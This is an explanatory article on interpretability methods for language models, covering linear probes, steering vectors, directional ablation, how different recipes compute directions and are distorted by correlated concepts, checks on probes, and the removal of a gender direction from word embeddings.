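# Reading a Model's Behaviour from Single Directions and Linear Probes: Methods, Evidence and Limits

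## What a direction in a language model is

A direction in a language model is a list of numbers that defines one line through the space of the model's internal states. Researchers look for directions that represent a single concept, such as the truth of a statement or the model's tendency to refuse a request. They can use such a direction to measure how strongly the concept is present while the model runs, and to try to push the model towards or away from it. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. It is of interest for AI safety because a model's internal state may hold information that its written answers leave out.

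### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares this first vector to a definition without context. The token "bank" starts with the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about loans. The layers supply the context. Each has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately.

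Neither block overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

*h*(ℓ) = *h*(0) + everything that the attention blocks and perceptrons have added up to layer ℓ

Here *h*(0) is the first, context-free vector. After the last layer the model turns the total into a score for every possible next token.

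An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. In the residual stream of a mid-sized open model, this list has a few thousand entries. A sentence of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 640 such lists, so researchers studying a concept have to choose which to use. Some use the activation at the last token of the prompt, while others average the activations over the whole text.

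Usually, no single entry of an activation stands for one concept. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain, and no operation in the residual stream treats individual entries specially. A concept may therefore lie along any line through the space, including one that combines many entries, which is why researchers look for directions.

### Reading, adding and removing

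In a three-dimensional example, let the activation be *h* = (2, 1, −1) and the direction be *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. To project *h* onto *v*, we multiply them entry by entry and add the products, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2. This number measures how far the activation lies along the direction. A second activation, (−1, 0.5, 3), gives −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2. Its large third entry makes no difference because the third entry of *v* is zero. In general, projection discards any part of the activation at right angles to the direction.

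Reading a concept means using this number to decide whether the concept is present. A linear probe is a classifier that does this by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, and its weights are the direction. With a threshold of 1, the probe detects the concept only in the first of the two activations. Researchers usually obtain the weights from examples they have labelled, and the choice of method matters a good deal.

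The other two operations change the activation while the model runs. Adding 3 × *v* to *h* gives (3.8, 3.4, −1), and a vector used in this way is called a steering vector. Directional ablation removes the activation's component along *v*. In this example, it subtracts 2 × *v* from *h*, leaving (0.8, −0.6, −1), whose projection onto *v* is 0. The later layers then compute from the altered activation, and the researcher compares the model's output with its output without the change.

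Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) show in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that adding a direction to a model's activation raises the reading along that direction by the amount added times the direction's squared length. In the example, the reading goes from 2 to 5. This follows from algebra and would hold even for a random vector that means nothing to the model, so only the model's output is informative here.

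### Scoring a probe, and patching

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the readings 5, 3 and 1, and three false ones 2, 0 and −1. The true statement has the higher reading in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score well below 0.5 means that the probe systematically ranks negative examples above positive ones. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it ignores the threshold used to classify examples. If all the readings on a new dataset have drifted to one side of the old threshold, a probe can score 1 and still misclassify half the examples.

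Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of a model's computation matter. They run the model on two inputs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". They then run the first input again, but replace the activation at one chosen place with the one from the Colosseum run and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal. Barez and colleagues give the standard score, which is the change the patch causes divided by the full difference between the two original runs. If the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris" is −4 in the first run and 6 in the second, and the patch raises it to 3.5 in the third, the patch has recovered 7.5 of 10 points, or 75%. The ratio can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, which makes it hard to interpret when the two original runs barely differ. To test a single direction rather than the whole activation at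 that place, researchers can swap only the component along that direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

None of this arithmetic guarantees that a concept lies along a line. The assumption that it does is the linear representation hypothesis, which goes back at least to the discovery that simple arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, separated two versions of it. In the weak form, models represent "some or many" of the features they use as directions. In the strong form they represent all of them so, or the vast majority. ("Feature" is the field's word for a concept as the model represents it.)

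Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative. Smith also warned that the many successes are little evidence for the strong form, because people who search for directions find the concepts that have them and may assume those are typical. In a review added to the essay later, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. There are now counterexamples, such as some models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle, which no single line can capture. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and the evidence does not seem to support a stronger claim.

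Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic drew a finer distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). An earlier definition from Olah's own group had run together two ideas, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second the deeper one, and it comes to two claims:

- Features combine by addition. If a text is angry and in French, its activation contains the anger direction times some strength plus the French direction times some strength.
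- Intensity is length. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the activation extends along its direction.

Both claims matter to anyone who uses a probe. If addition failed, and anger lay along one line in English and another in French, then a direction found on English examples would give wrong readings on French ones. The second claim needs care. For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, the length may track the degree. For an entity such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the length is closer to how strongly the text brings the thing to mind. So if one answer scores 4 on a "deception" direction and another scores 2, the first does not necessarily contain twice as much deception.

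In a space of *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more fit if they may overlap slightly. The superposition hypothesis says that models use this to store more features than they have dimensions. The overlap makes features interfere with one another. Two directions 85 degrees apart overlap by about 9%, so a feature present at strength 10 produces a false reading of nearly 0.9 on the other. This is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if at most *k* of *m* features are active together, a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to store them all and still read each one linearly. For a fixed *k*, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This result shows only that such storage is possible. Barez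 and colleagues stress that superposition in large models is still a hypothesis, since neurons that respond to several concepts can arise for other reasons.

### Readable and used

Even if a probe reads a concept from a model's activations almost without error, the model may not use that concept. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that the literature often conflates. The first, about formation, is that processing the input produces an activation from which a linear function can recover the concept. The second, about use, is that the later layers depend on that representation when they produce the output. A probe can support only the first claim, and supporting the second requires an intervention.

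A probe may do well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers also train it on random labels for the same words, which is called a control task. To test whether a model uses the directions a probe finds, Elazar and colleagues removed those directions and measured how much the model's performance changed, as described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026).

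The clearest example of how far apart the two claims can be is *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which examined Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training, in six sizes and at eight of those snapshots. Probes could read the target variable long before the largest model could answer with it. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.99 from the first snapshot on, after only 1,000 training steps. The largest model's own answers scored as low as 0.524 on the same measure, barely better than guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the last snapshot. Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same size. The effects were not detectably different in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, and in four early ones adding the probe's direction made the answers worse.

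This result is evidence against assuming that a direction good for reading a model's behaviour is also good for steering it, but it has limits. A probe that is nearly perfect on a barely trained model is probably detecting something simple in the prompt's wording. Xun deliberately used the simplest intervention available, one push at one layer, and others might have worked where it failed.

A second experiment, in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), used a sparse autoencoder to break a true/false probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into pieces. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The paper ranked the pieces by how closely they matched the probe and again by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing pieces that ranked high on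 both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of pieces that ranked high only on matching the probe flipped 6%, against 1% for random pieces, and mostly changed the probe's own reading. A single probe can therefore combine pieces that the model relies on with others that it largely ignores, and the probe's weights alone are not enough to tell them apart.

If adding a vector changes the model's behaviour, the vector has causal influence, but the model need not normally use that direction. Barez and colleagues point out that the addition may shift several features at once, or act through a pathway that has little to do with how the model usually produces the behaviour. Ablation is a closer test of whether the model uses the direction, because it shows what the model loses without it. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing that loss with the loss from random removals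 of the same size and checking unrelated behaviours for damage.

To keep such claims apart, Lee and colleagues propose that each should name the model, the place in it (the layer and, where it matters, the token position), the concept as the study defines it, and the data. A concept is then linearly represented if some linear function of the activations at that place predicts it on that data with an average error below a stated limit. The model uses the representation if a specified change to it alters the output as a change in the concept would. "This model represents truth linearly" doesn't meet this standard because it leaves out the layer and the data. A testable version would be "At layer 15 of this model, a linear probe tells true from false statements about cities with at most 5% errors."

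The four items are listed because results vary with each of them. A finding from one model may not hold in another trained on different data. The mathematical arguments for linear structure mostly concern the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. One study defines "gender" using pairs like king and queen, and another uses biased sentences about nurses. One set of word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

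A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but no number of them can refute the weak form, because its defender can always reply that the failed concept was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore doubt that the weak form deserves to be called a hypothesis, and they think this is more than a question of wording. They counted 11 new papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers cite it to justify linear tools without testing whether it holds for the layer and concept they study.

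The weak form is arguably true, since a few uncontroversial examples are enough to establish it. Smith later gave "well supported" roughly this meaning, explaining that people can often find things that a network represents with a direction. But the weak form gives no reason to expect that a new concept in a new model will have a direction, and according to Lee and colleagues, no theory yet predicts which concepts will. One possible clue is that relations between words that often occur together in the training data, such as a country and its capital, tend to be linear, while relations between words that occur together less often, such as a company and its chief executive, do not. We don't know whether frequency is the cause.

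## How a direction is computed, and how correlated concepts distort it

To find a direction for a concept, researchers collect examples with the concept and examples without it, run the model on both, and record one activation per example. They then use a short calculation to turn the two groups of activations into a single vector. Several methods exist for this step, and they can give clearly different directions from the same activations. This usually happens because a second concept also varies across the examples.

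### Examples, tokens and layers

Researchers try to write examples in pairs that differ in little besides the concept, such as "The city of Lyon is in France" and "The city of Lyon is in Peru". Any other difference between the two groups can become part of the direction.

Researchers also have to choose which token's activation to use. The usual choice is the last token, as in the steering benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025), because only its activation can reflect the whole text. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) end their prompts with an unfinished sentence such as "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", so that predicting the next word requires estimating the concept.

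A direction can become less accurate at the last token when the prompt suggests an answer. Zou and colleagues found this when they used a direction to judge how happy a situation was. With the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model, accuracy at the last token fell from 79.2% to 67.8% when the prompt included a user's remark suggesting a random answer. At the word "happiness" in the same prompt, it fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%. The activation at the last token probably mixes the model's estimate with whatever else will affect its reply.

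Researchers usually choose the layer by computing a direction at every layer and keeping the one that works best on a few labelled examples. Those examples must be separate from the final test, since the best of 32 layers will look good partly by luck. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used activation patching instead. They took a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Three groups of activations affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". One was over the city's name, another held the finished answer, and the third was over the end of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark took their activations from the third group. Patching has the advantage of finding activations that affect the model's output before anyone has trained a probe.

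### The recipes on one example

Suppose that an activation has only two entries and is the sum of two concepts:

*h* = *t*(1, 0) + *f*(0.6, 0.8)

Here *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The other concept, *f*, is a nuisance, something the researcher is not interested in, such as whether the statement is about a familiar subject. It is either 2 or −2, so it is the stronger of the two. The two directions overlap, since they are 53 degrees apart rather than 90. There are four possible activations:

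| | *f* = 2 | *f* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| True | (2.2, 1.6) | (−0.2, −1.6) |
| False | (0.2, 1.6) | (−2.2, −1.6) |

Let all four be equally common at first, so that *t* and *f* are independent.

The simplest recipe is the mean difference. If μ₊ is the average activation of the true statements and μ₋ that of the false ones, the direction is

*v* = μ₊ − μ₋

In the example, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), because the nuisance cancels out within each group. Their difference is (2, 0), which lies along the truth direction. This method requires no fitting and assumes only that everything apart from the concept has the same average in both groups. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) derives a similar method by treating the difference within each pair as a noisy sample of the true direction. The best estimate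 is then the sum of these differences, each scaled to length 1 so that long differences count no more than short ones.

But the mean difference is a poor classifier here. Along (1, 0), the true statements have readings of 2.2 and −0.2, and the false ones have readings of 0.2 and −2.2. A threshold of 0, halfway between the two averages, misclassifies half of the statements. The AUROC is 0.75, since the false statement has the higher reading in one of the four true-false pairs.

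Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936, corrects for this. Its weights are

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how widely the activations scatter around their own group's average in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the mean difference wherever the scatter is large. In the example all the scatter lies along (0.6, 0.8), and Σ has no inverse until we add slight random noise to the activations. The weights then point along (0.8, −0.6), 37 degrees away from the truth direction and at right angles to the nuisance. Every true statement now has a reading of about 0.8 and every false one about −0.8, so the classification is perfect. More generally, if each group forms a bell-shaped cloud and the two clouds have the same covariance, no other classifier makes fewer errors.

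In practice, Σ is hard to estimate. If each activation has 4,096 entries, the estimate has no inverse unless it is computed from more than 4,096 examples, and many studies have a few hundred at most. The standard remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of the estimate. The larger the constant, the closer the resulting direction is to the plain mean difference.

Logistic regression, probably the most common way to train a probe, models the probability that a statement is true as

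*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

and adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* in small steps to make the correct labels as probable as possible. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises steadily along *w*. If the weights start at zero, the first step points along or near the mean difference, but Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out that later steps can lead well away from it, especially when examples are few. In the example, the weights start along (1, 0) and gradually turn towards (0.8, −0.6). When a line can separate the groups completely, logistic regression ends up with the line that leaves the widest gap between them. Many researchers also penalise large weights, and a strong enough penalty keeps the direction close to the mean difference.

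The fourth recipe, from Zou and colleagues, uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They call it linear artificial tomography, and it has four steps:

1. Divide the examples into pairs, typically between 5 and 128 of them.
2. Subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and scale each difference to length 1.
3. Take the first principal component of these differences.
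4. Choose its sign, since *v* and −*v* fit equally well. The software library *EasySteer* (2025) flips the vector if the positive examples have the lower average reading.

The method needs labels only to set the sign and choose a layer, so Zou and colleagues describe it as unsupervised. (Contrast-consistent search also looks for truth without labels, but relies on logical consistency.) The method assumes that the concept is what varies most within the pairs. If each pair in the example consists of a true and a false statement with the same *f*, every difference lies along (1, 0) and the method recovers the truth direction. Zou and colleagues also report that random pairs often work well. They work poorly in the example, giving a direction of about (0.79, 0.62), which is 38 degrees from the truth direction and only 15 from the nuisance direction.

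Im and Li object that the method fails in the ideal case, where every pair differs by exactly the same vector, because the differences then don't vary and so have no first principal component. This is true of the version they analyse, which always subtracts the negative example from the positive one. But when Zou and colleagues pair two prompts for the same text, their formula reverses the sign of every second difference, so the differences do vary, and along exactly the right line. The more general objection, that the largest variation may have nothing to do with the concept, is harder to answer. When Im and Li plotted a model's activations for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the positive and negative examples differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one the method had found.

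### When the concepts occur together

So far the nuisance has been independent of truth. Now suppose that *f* has the same sign as *t* in 90% of the training examples. This could easily happen if most of the true statements were about familiar subjects. The nuisance no longer cancels out. Its average is 1.6 among the true statements and −1.6 among the false ones, so half the mean difference is

(1, 0) + 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.96, 1.28)

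This direction is 33 degrees from the truth direction. On the training data, the probe's AUROC rises to 0.99 because the nuisance now helps separate true statements from false ones. On data where the agreement is reversed, so that *f* and *t* have opposite signs in 90% of cases, the AUROC is 0.19, which means the probe usually ranks false statements above true ones.

| Recipe | Direction, *f* independent | AUROC | Direction, 90% agreement | AUROC in training | AUROC, agreement reversed |
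|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0.75 | (0.84, 0.55) | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Discriminant analysis | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| First component, random pairs | (0.79, 0.62) | 0.75 | (0.83, 0.56) | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The correlation does not distort the directions found by discriminant analysis and logistic regression, but only because the two concepts disagree in 10% of the examples. In a training set of 50 statements, that is five examples. In a real model, those five would have to be enough to distinguish the concepts in thousands of dimensions and with far more noise, so both methods will probably do worse in practice than in the table.

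If *f* and *t* always agree, no method can separate them. Every true statement has the activation (2.2, 1.6) and every false one (−2.2, −1.6), as if the model had a single truth direction along (2.2, 1.6) and no nuisance. All four recipes return that direction. Its AUROC is 1 on the training data and 0 on data where the two concepts always disagree. The only remedy is to find or write examples in which *f* and *t* disagree.

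### Reading a concept and writing it

Even when concepts are independent, the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction along which the concept changes the activation, and this difference matters for steering.

Adding the mean difference (2, 0) to the two false activations in the example turns them into the two true ones. Adding (1.28, −0.96), a multiple of the discriminant direction, raises the discriminant reading by the same amount, but it raises *t* by 2 and also lowers *f* by 1.2. This gives *t* its value for true statements but moves *f* from 2 to 0.8, or from −2 to −3.2, and neither new value occurs in the data. A reading along the discriminant direction would not show the change in *f*, because that direction was chosen to ignore *f*.

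Im and Li prove a general version of this. For pairs of positive and negative activations, the mean difference is the single vector *v* that minimises the average of |*h*₊ − *h*₋ − *v*|², the squared distance that remains after shifting each negative example towards its partner. This holds for the same reason that an average minimises squared distance to a set of numbers. The mean difference is therefore the best shift for the activations as a group, though not for each example. Because the theorem doesn't cover the model's behaviour, they also steered a LLaMA chat model towards seven behaviours, using the same layer for every method and choosing each vector's strength on separate data. The mean difference performed best on all seven. For corrigibility, the model chose the intended answer 90% of the time with the mean difference, against 82% with a classifier's weights and 68% with the first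 component of the differences.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, used image classifiers to test more directly how closely computed directions match the true one. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared each image's activation with and without the concept. This gave them the true direction, which is rarely available for language models. At all 13 layers they examined, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier were, but the weights better separated images with the concept from those without it.

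In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison on language models that covers both reading and steering. They computed directions for 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models, with 144 training examples per concept. For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score combined the three ratings so that a failure on any one lowered it.

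| Method | Reading (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First component of random differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good at reading, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. The two component methods were much worse than the probe at reading and slightly better at steering. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each direction, so differences in length are unlikely to explain the steering gap. None of these methods steered well, whereas asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored 0.894.

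Marks and Tegmark found a similar gap for truth. They used directions trained on statements about cities to shift LLaMA-2-13B's answers about false statements towards its usual answers about true ones. The logistic regression direction moved the answers only 13% of the way and the mean difference moved them 77%, though the two probes were about equally accurate. On the 70B model the figures were 55% and 58%, so the mean difference's advantage may depend on the model. Other methods can also steer better than the mean difference. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, the component methods steered best on pictures with added watermarks or visual noise, although other methods were better at detection.

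Reading and steering are still related. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that mean-difference vectors steer more reliably when the positive and negative activations are well separated, whether one measures separation along the mean difference, the discriminant direction or the logistic regression weights. A concept that is hard to read along any of these directions is therefore a poor candidate for steering. Overlap between concepts may also help explain why Xun's nearly perfect probes mostly steered no better than random vectors, but Xun's experiment did not test this.

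### Why probe weights are not displacements

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a steering vector and a probe's weights are different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers of the same length and researchers often compare them or swap one for the other. A steering vector is the difference between two activations, while a probe's weights are a rule for turning an activation into a number. Changing the coordinates used for the activations affects the two differently.

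Suppose that every activation *h* becomes *Ah*, where *A* is a matrix that can be undone. Displacements and weights then change as follows:

- a displacement *v* becomes *Av*
- probe weights *w* become (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*, which keeps every reading the same

In the example, the weights (1, −0.75) recover *t* exactly. For the activation (2.2, 1.6), they give 2.2 − 1.2 = 1. If we double the second entry of every activation, this one becomes (2.2, 3.2), and we must halve the second weight to −0.375 to get the same answer. Doubling the second weight instead, as we would double the second entry of a displacement, would give −2.6.

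This change leaves the truth displacement at (1, 0) but reduces its angle to the probe weights from 37 degrees to 21. If we had halved the second entry instead, the angle would be 56 degrees. The activations still contain the same information, so we can learn little from the angle alone about how truth is represented.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the cosine between a probe and a steering vector is meaningful only if we treat lengths and angles in the original coordinates as real features of the representation. Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, would then change only how we describe the representation, but stretching one axis would change the representation itself. Adding a probe's weights to an activation also assumes a fixed scale, because if all activations double, a displacement must double too, while the weights must halve. Stretching an axis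 also changes the cosine between two probes, which is one reason some researchers weight such comparisons by the covariance of the activations.

Methods for computing a direction differ in how much they depend on the choice of coordinates. Under a linear change of coordinates, the mean difference transforms in the same way as any displacement between activations, and the discriminant weights transform so that each activation's score stays the same. Principal components depend on the choice of coordinates because stretching an axis increases the variance along it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights also depends on that choice.

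Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has particular coordinates, so its angles are facts about it. But a claim based on those angles then concerns only that model, and anyone who wants to generalise has to show that the angles are similar in other training runs. Inside a transformer's attention block, one can also change the coordinates of the vectors that the block compares, and compensate elsewhere, without altering any output. Angles between those vectors therefore can't be properties of what the model computes. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it does not rule out comparing angles there.

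Another response is to choose how to measure angles between directions. Park and colleagues, as summarised by Nguyen and Leng, define a "causal inner product" under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. In coordinates where truth and the nuisance are at right angles, the mean difference and the discriminant direction in the example coincide. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues object that nearly right angles are common in high-dimensional spaces and that the rescaling this inner product involves can itself produce them. Finding such angles after rescaling is therefore weak evidence that the model organises its concepts in this way.

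### Checking a probe

A high score can have several uninteresting explanations, and each calls for a different check.

The probe may have memorised its training data, which control tasks can reveal. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced these tasks. It studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled words with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only learn the labels by memorising them. The paper defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

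| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes performed equally well on the real task, but the neural network probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. This is a strong argument for linear probes, though even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

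Critics have questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same label. The control is therefore unlike language and is best solved by pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts reached 74.5% on a control task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Barez and colleagues conclude that low selectivity leaves open whether a probe relied on the intended property.

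Applying the idea to whole statements is harder. Because words recur, a probe can memorise their random labels and reproduce them on new text, but it can do no better than chance on the random label of a new statement. The control has to assign labels by something else that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed, which is more common for activations from early in the reasoning. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, to test whether the probe detects anything beyond position. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

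None of this protects against a correlated concept. In the example with 90% agreement, the nuisance concept is present in the activations, so the mean-difference probe would score 0.99 on the real labels and about 0.5 on random ones. It would look highly selective even though it mostly measures the nuisance concept.

A second check is to compare the direction with random ones. For steering, *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses a random vector of the same length, as Xun did. For reading, a random direction can score as well as the computed one. In the two-dimensional example with independent concepts, practically any direction has an AUROC of at least 0.75 once its sign is chosen using the labels, and about one in four separates the groups perfectly. The mean difference's AUROC of 0.75 would therefore be no evidence that it had found truth, even though it had. Random directions do much less well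 in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the baseline takes little compute and its value is seldom obvious in advance.

Another useful check is whether the concept can be detected from the text alone. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier that only counted words and never used the model's activations. It detected their concepts with an AUROC of 0.914, not far below the best direction's 0.942, so much of what those directions detected may have been vocabulary.

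The most informative way to check for a correlated concept is to test the probe on a different dataset. Marks and Tegmark held back a random fifth of their examples, which guards against memorisation, but those examples contain the same correlations as the rest. The mean-difference probe from the 90% example would still score 0.99 on them. It would score 0.75 on data where the nuisance was independent of truth and 0.19 where the agreement was reversed. Marks and Tegmark therefore also tested their probes on statements with other topics and sentence structures. Such a test can reveal only correlations that differ between the datasets, so a probe that passes may still depend on one that both share.

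Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed this literature and concluded that a score such as 87.8% means very little on its own. Researchers need a lower bound, such as the score of the same probe trained on a model with random weights, which is often surprisingly high, and an upper bound, such as the score of a system built specifically for the task. With both, he thought, probes can support relative claims, for instance that one property is easier to extract than another.

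Successful probes still don't show that the model uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read it from the models' activations. Interventions have had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a subject was singular or plural to adjust a model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from activations and showed that a property could be easy to read but matter little to the model's performance.

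## Gender: a direction that could be removed while the concept stayed

Researchers first found the gender direction in word embeddings, before the transformer was invented. Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. When researchers later deleted the direction, most of the information about gender remained in the vectors.

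### Arithmetic with words

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the difference between two word vectors can represent a relationship. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen", so

*king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen*

A program can solve "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing *b* − *a* + *c* and returning the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. This method completes "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to" with "Japan", although nobody trained the vectors to solve analogies.

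The effect is less general than the famous examples suggest. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early analogy test but under 30% on the larger BATS. The standard procedure also helps the arithmetic by excluding *c* from the possible answers. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues explained in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that programs do this because *c* itself is often the word nearest the result. An answer of "queen" may therefore mean only that "queen" is the closest word to "king" on the female side.

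Part of the trouble may be that other properties change along with the intended one. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for the same king-queen parallelograms among the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. Projecting out directions for unrelated properties made the parallelograms much clearer.

### Removing one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with 300-entry vectors trained on Google News. The arithmetic that found "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They wanted to remove such stereotypes but keep the difference between "king" and "queen", and did so in three steps:

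1. Find the direction. They subtracted the vectors within ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and took the first principal component *g* of the differences. The differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have several meanings, but one component explained far more of their variation than any other.
2. Neutralise. They replaced the vector *w* of every word that is not gendered by definition with *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*, and rescaled it to length 1.
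3. Equalise. They adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both were equally far from every neutralised word, including "babysit".

Crowd workers then judged the 150 best analogies that the vectors produced for "she" and "he". The share they considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. "He is to doctor as she is to" now gave "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of the vectors hardly changed.

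Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could also be indirect. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. After the treatment, "receptionist" moved down the list of words closest to "softball", but they had no independent measure of how much indirect bias there should have been.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that most of the gender information remained after the gender direction *g* was projected out. Projection removes each word's component along *g* but hardly changes the distances between ordinary words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg labelled words as male or female by their original projection onto *g*, then tested whether these labels could still be predicted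 from the altered vectors.

| Test | Original vectors | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters, agreement with gender | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 biased words, accuracy on 4,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and the bias of its neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| The same correlation for professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 |

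The clustering result is the most striking because the algorithm split the words almost perfectly by gender without any labels. Zhao and colleagues used another method, training new vectors with gender concentrated in a single entry that users could drop. This method did worse on the classifier test, because the classifier could still predict gender with 96.53% accuracy. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

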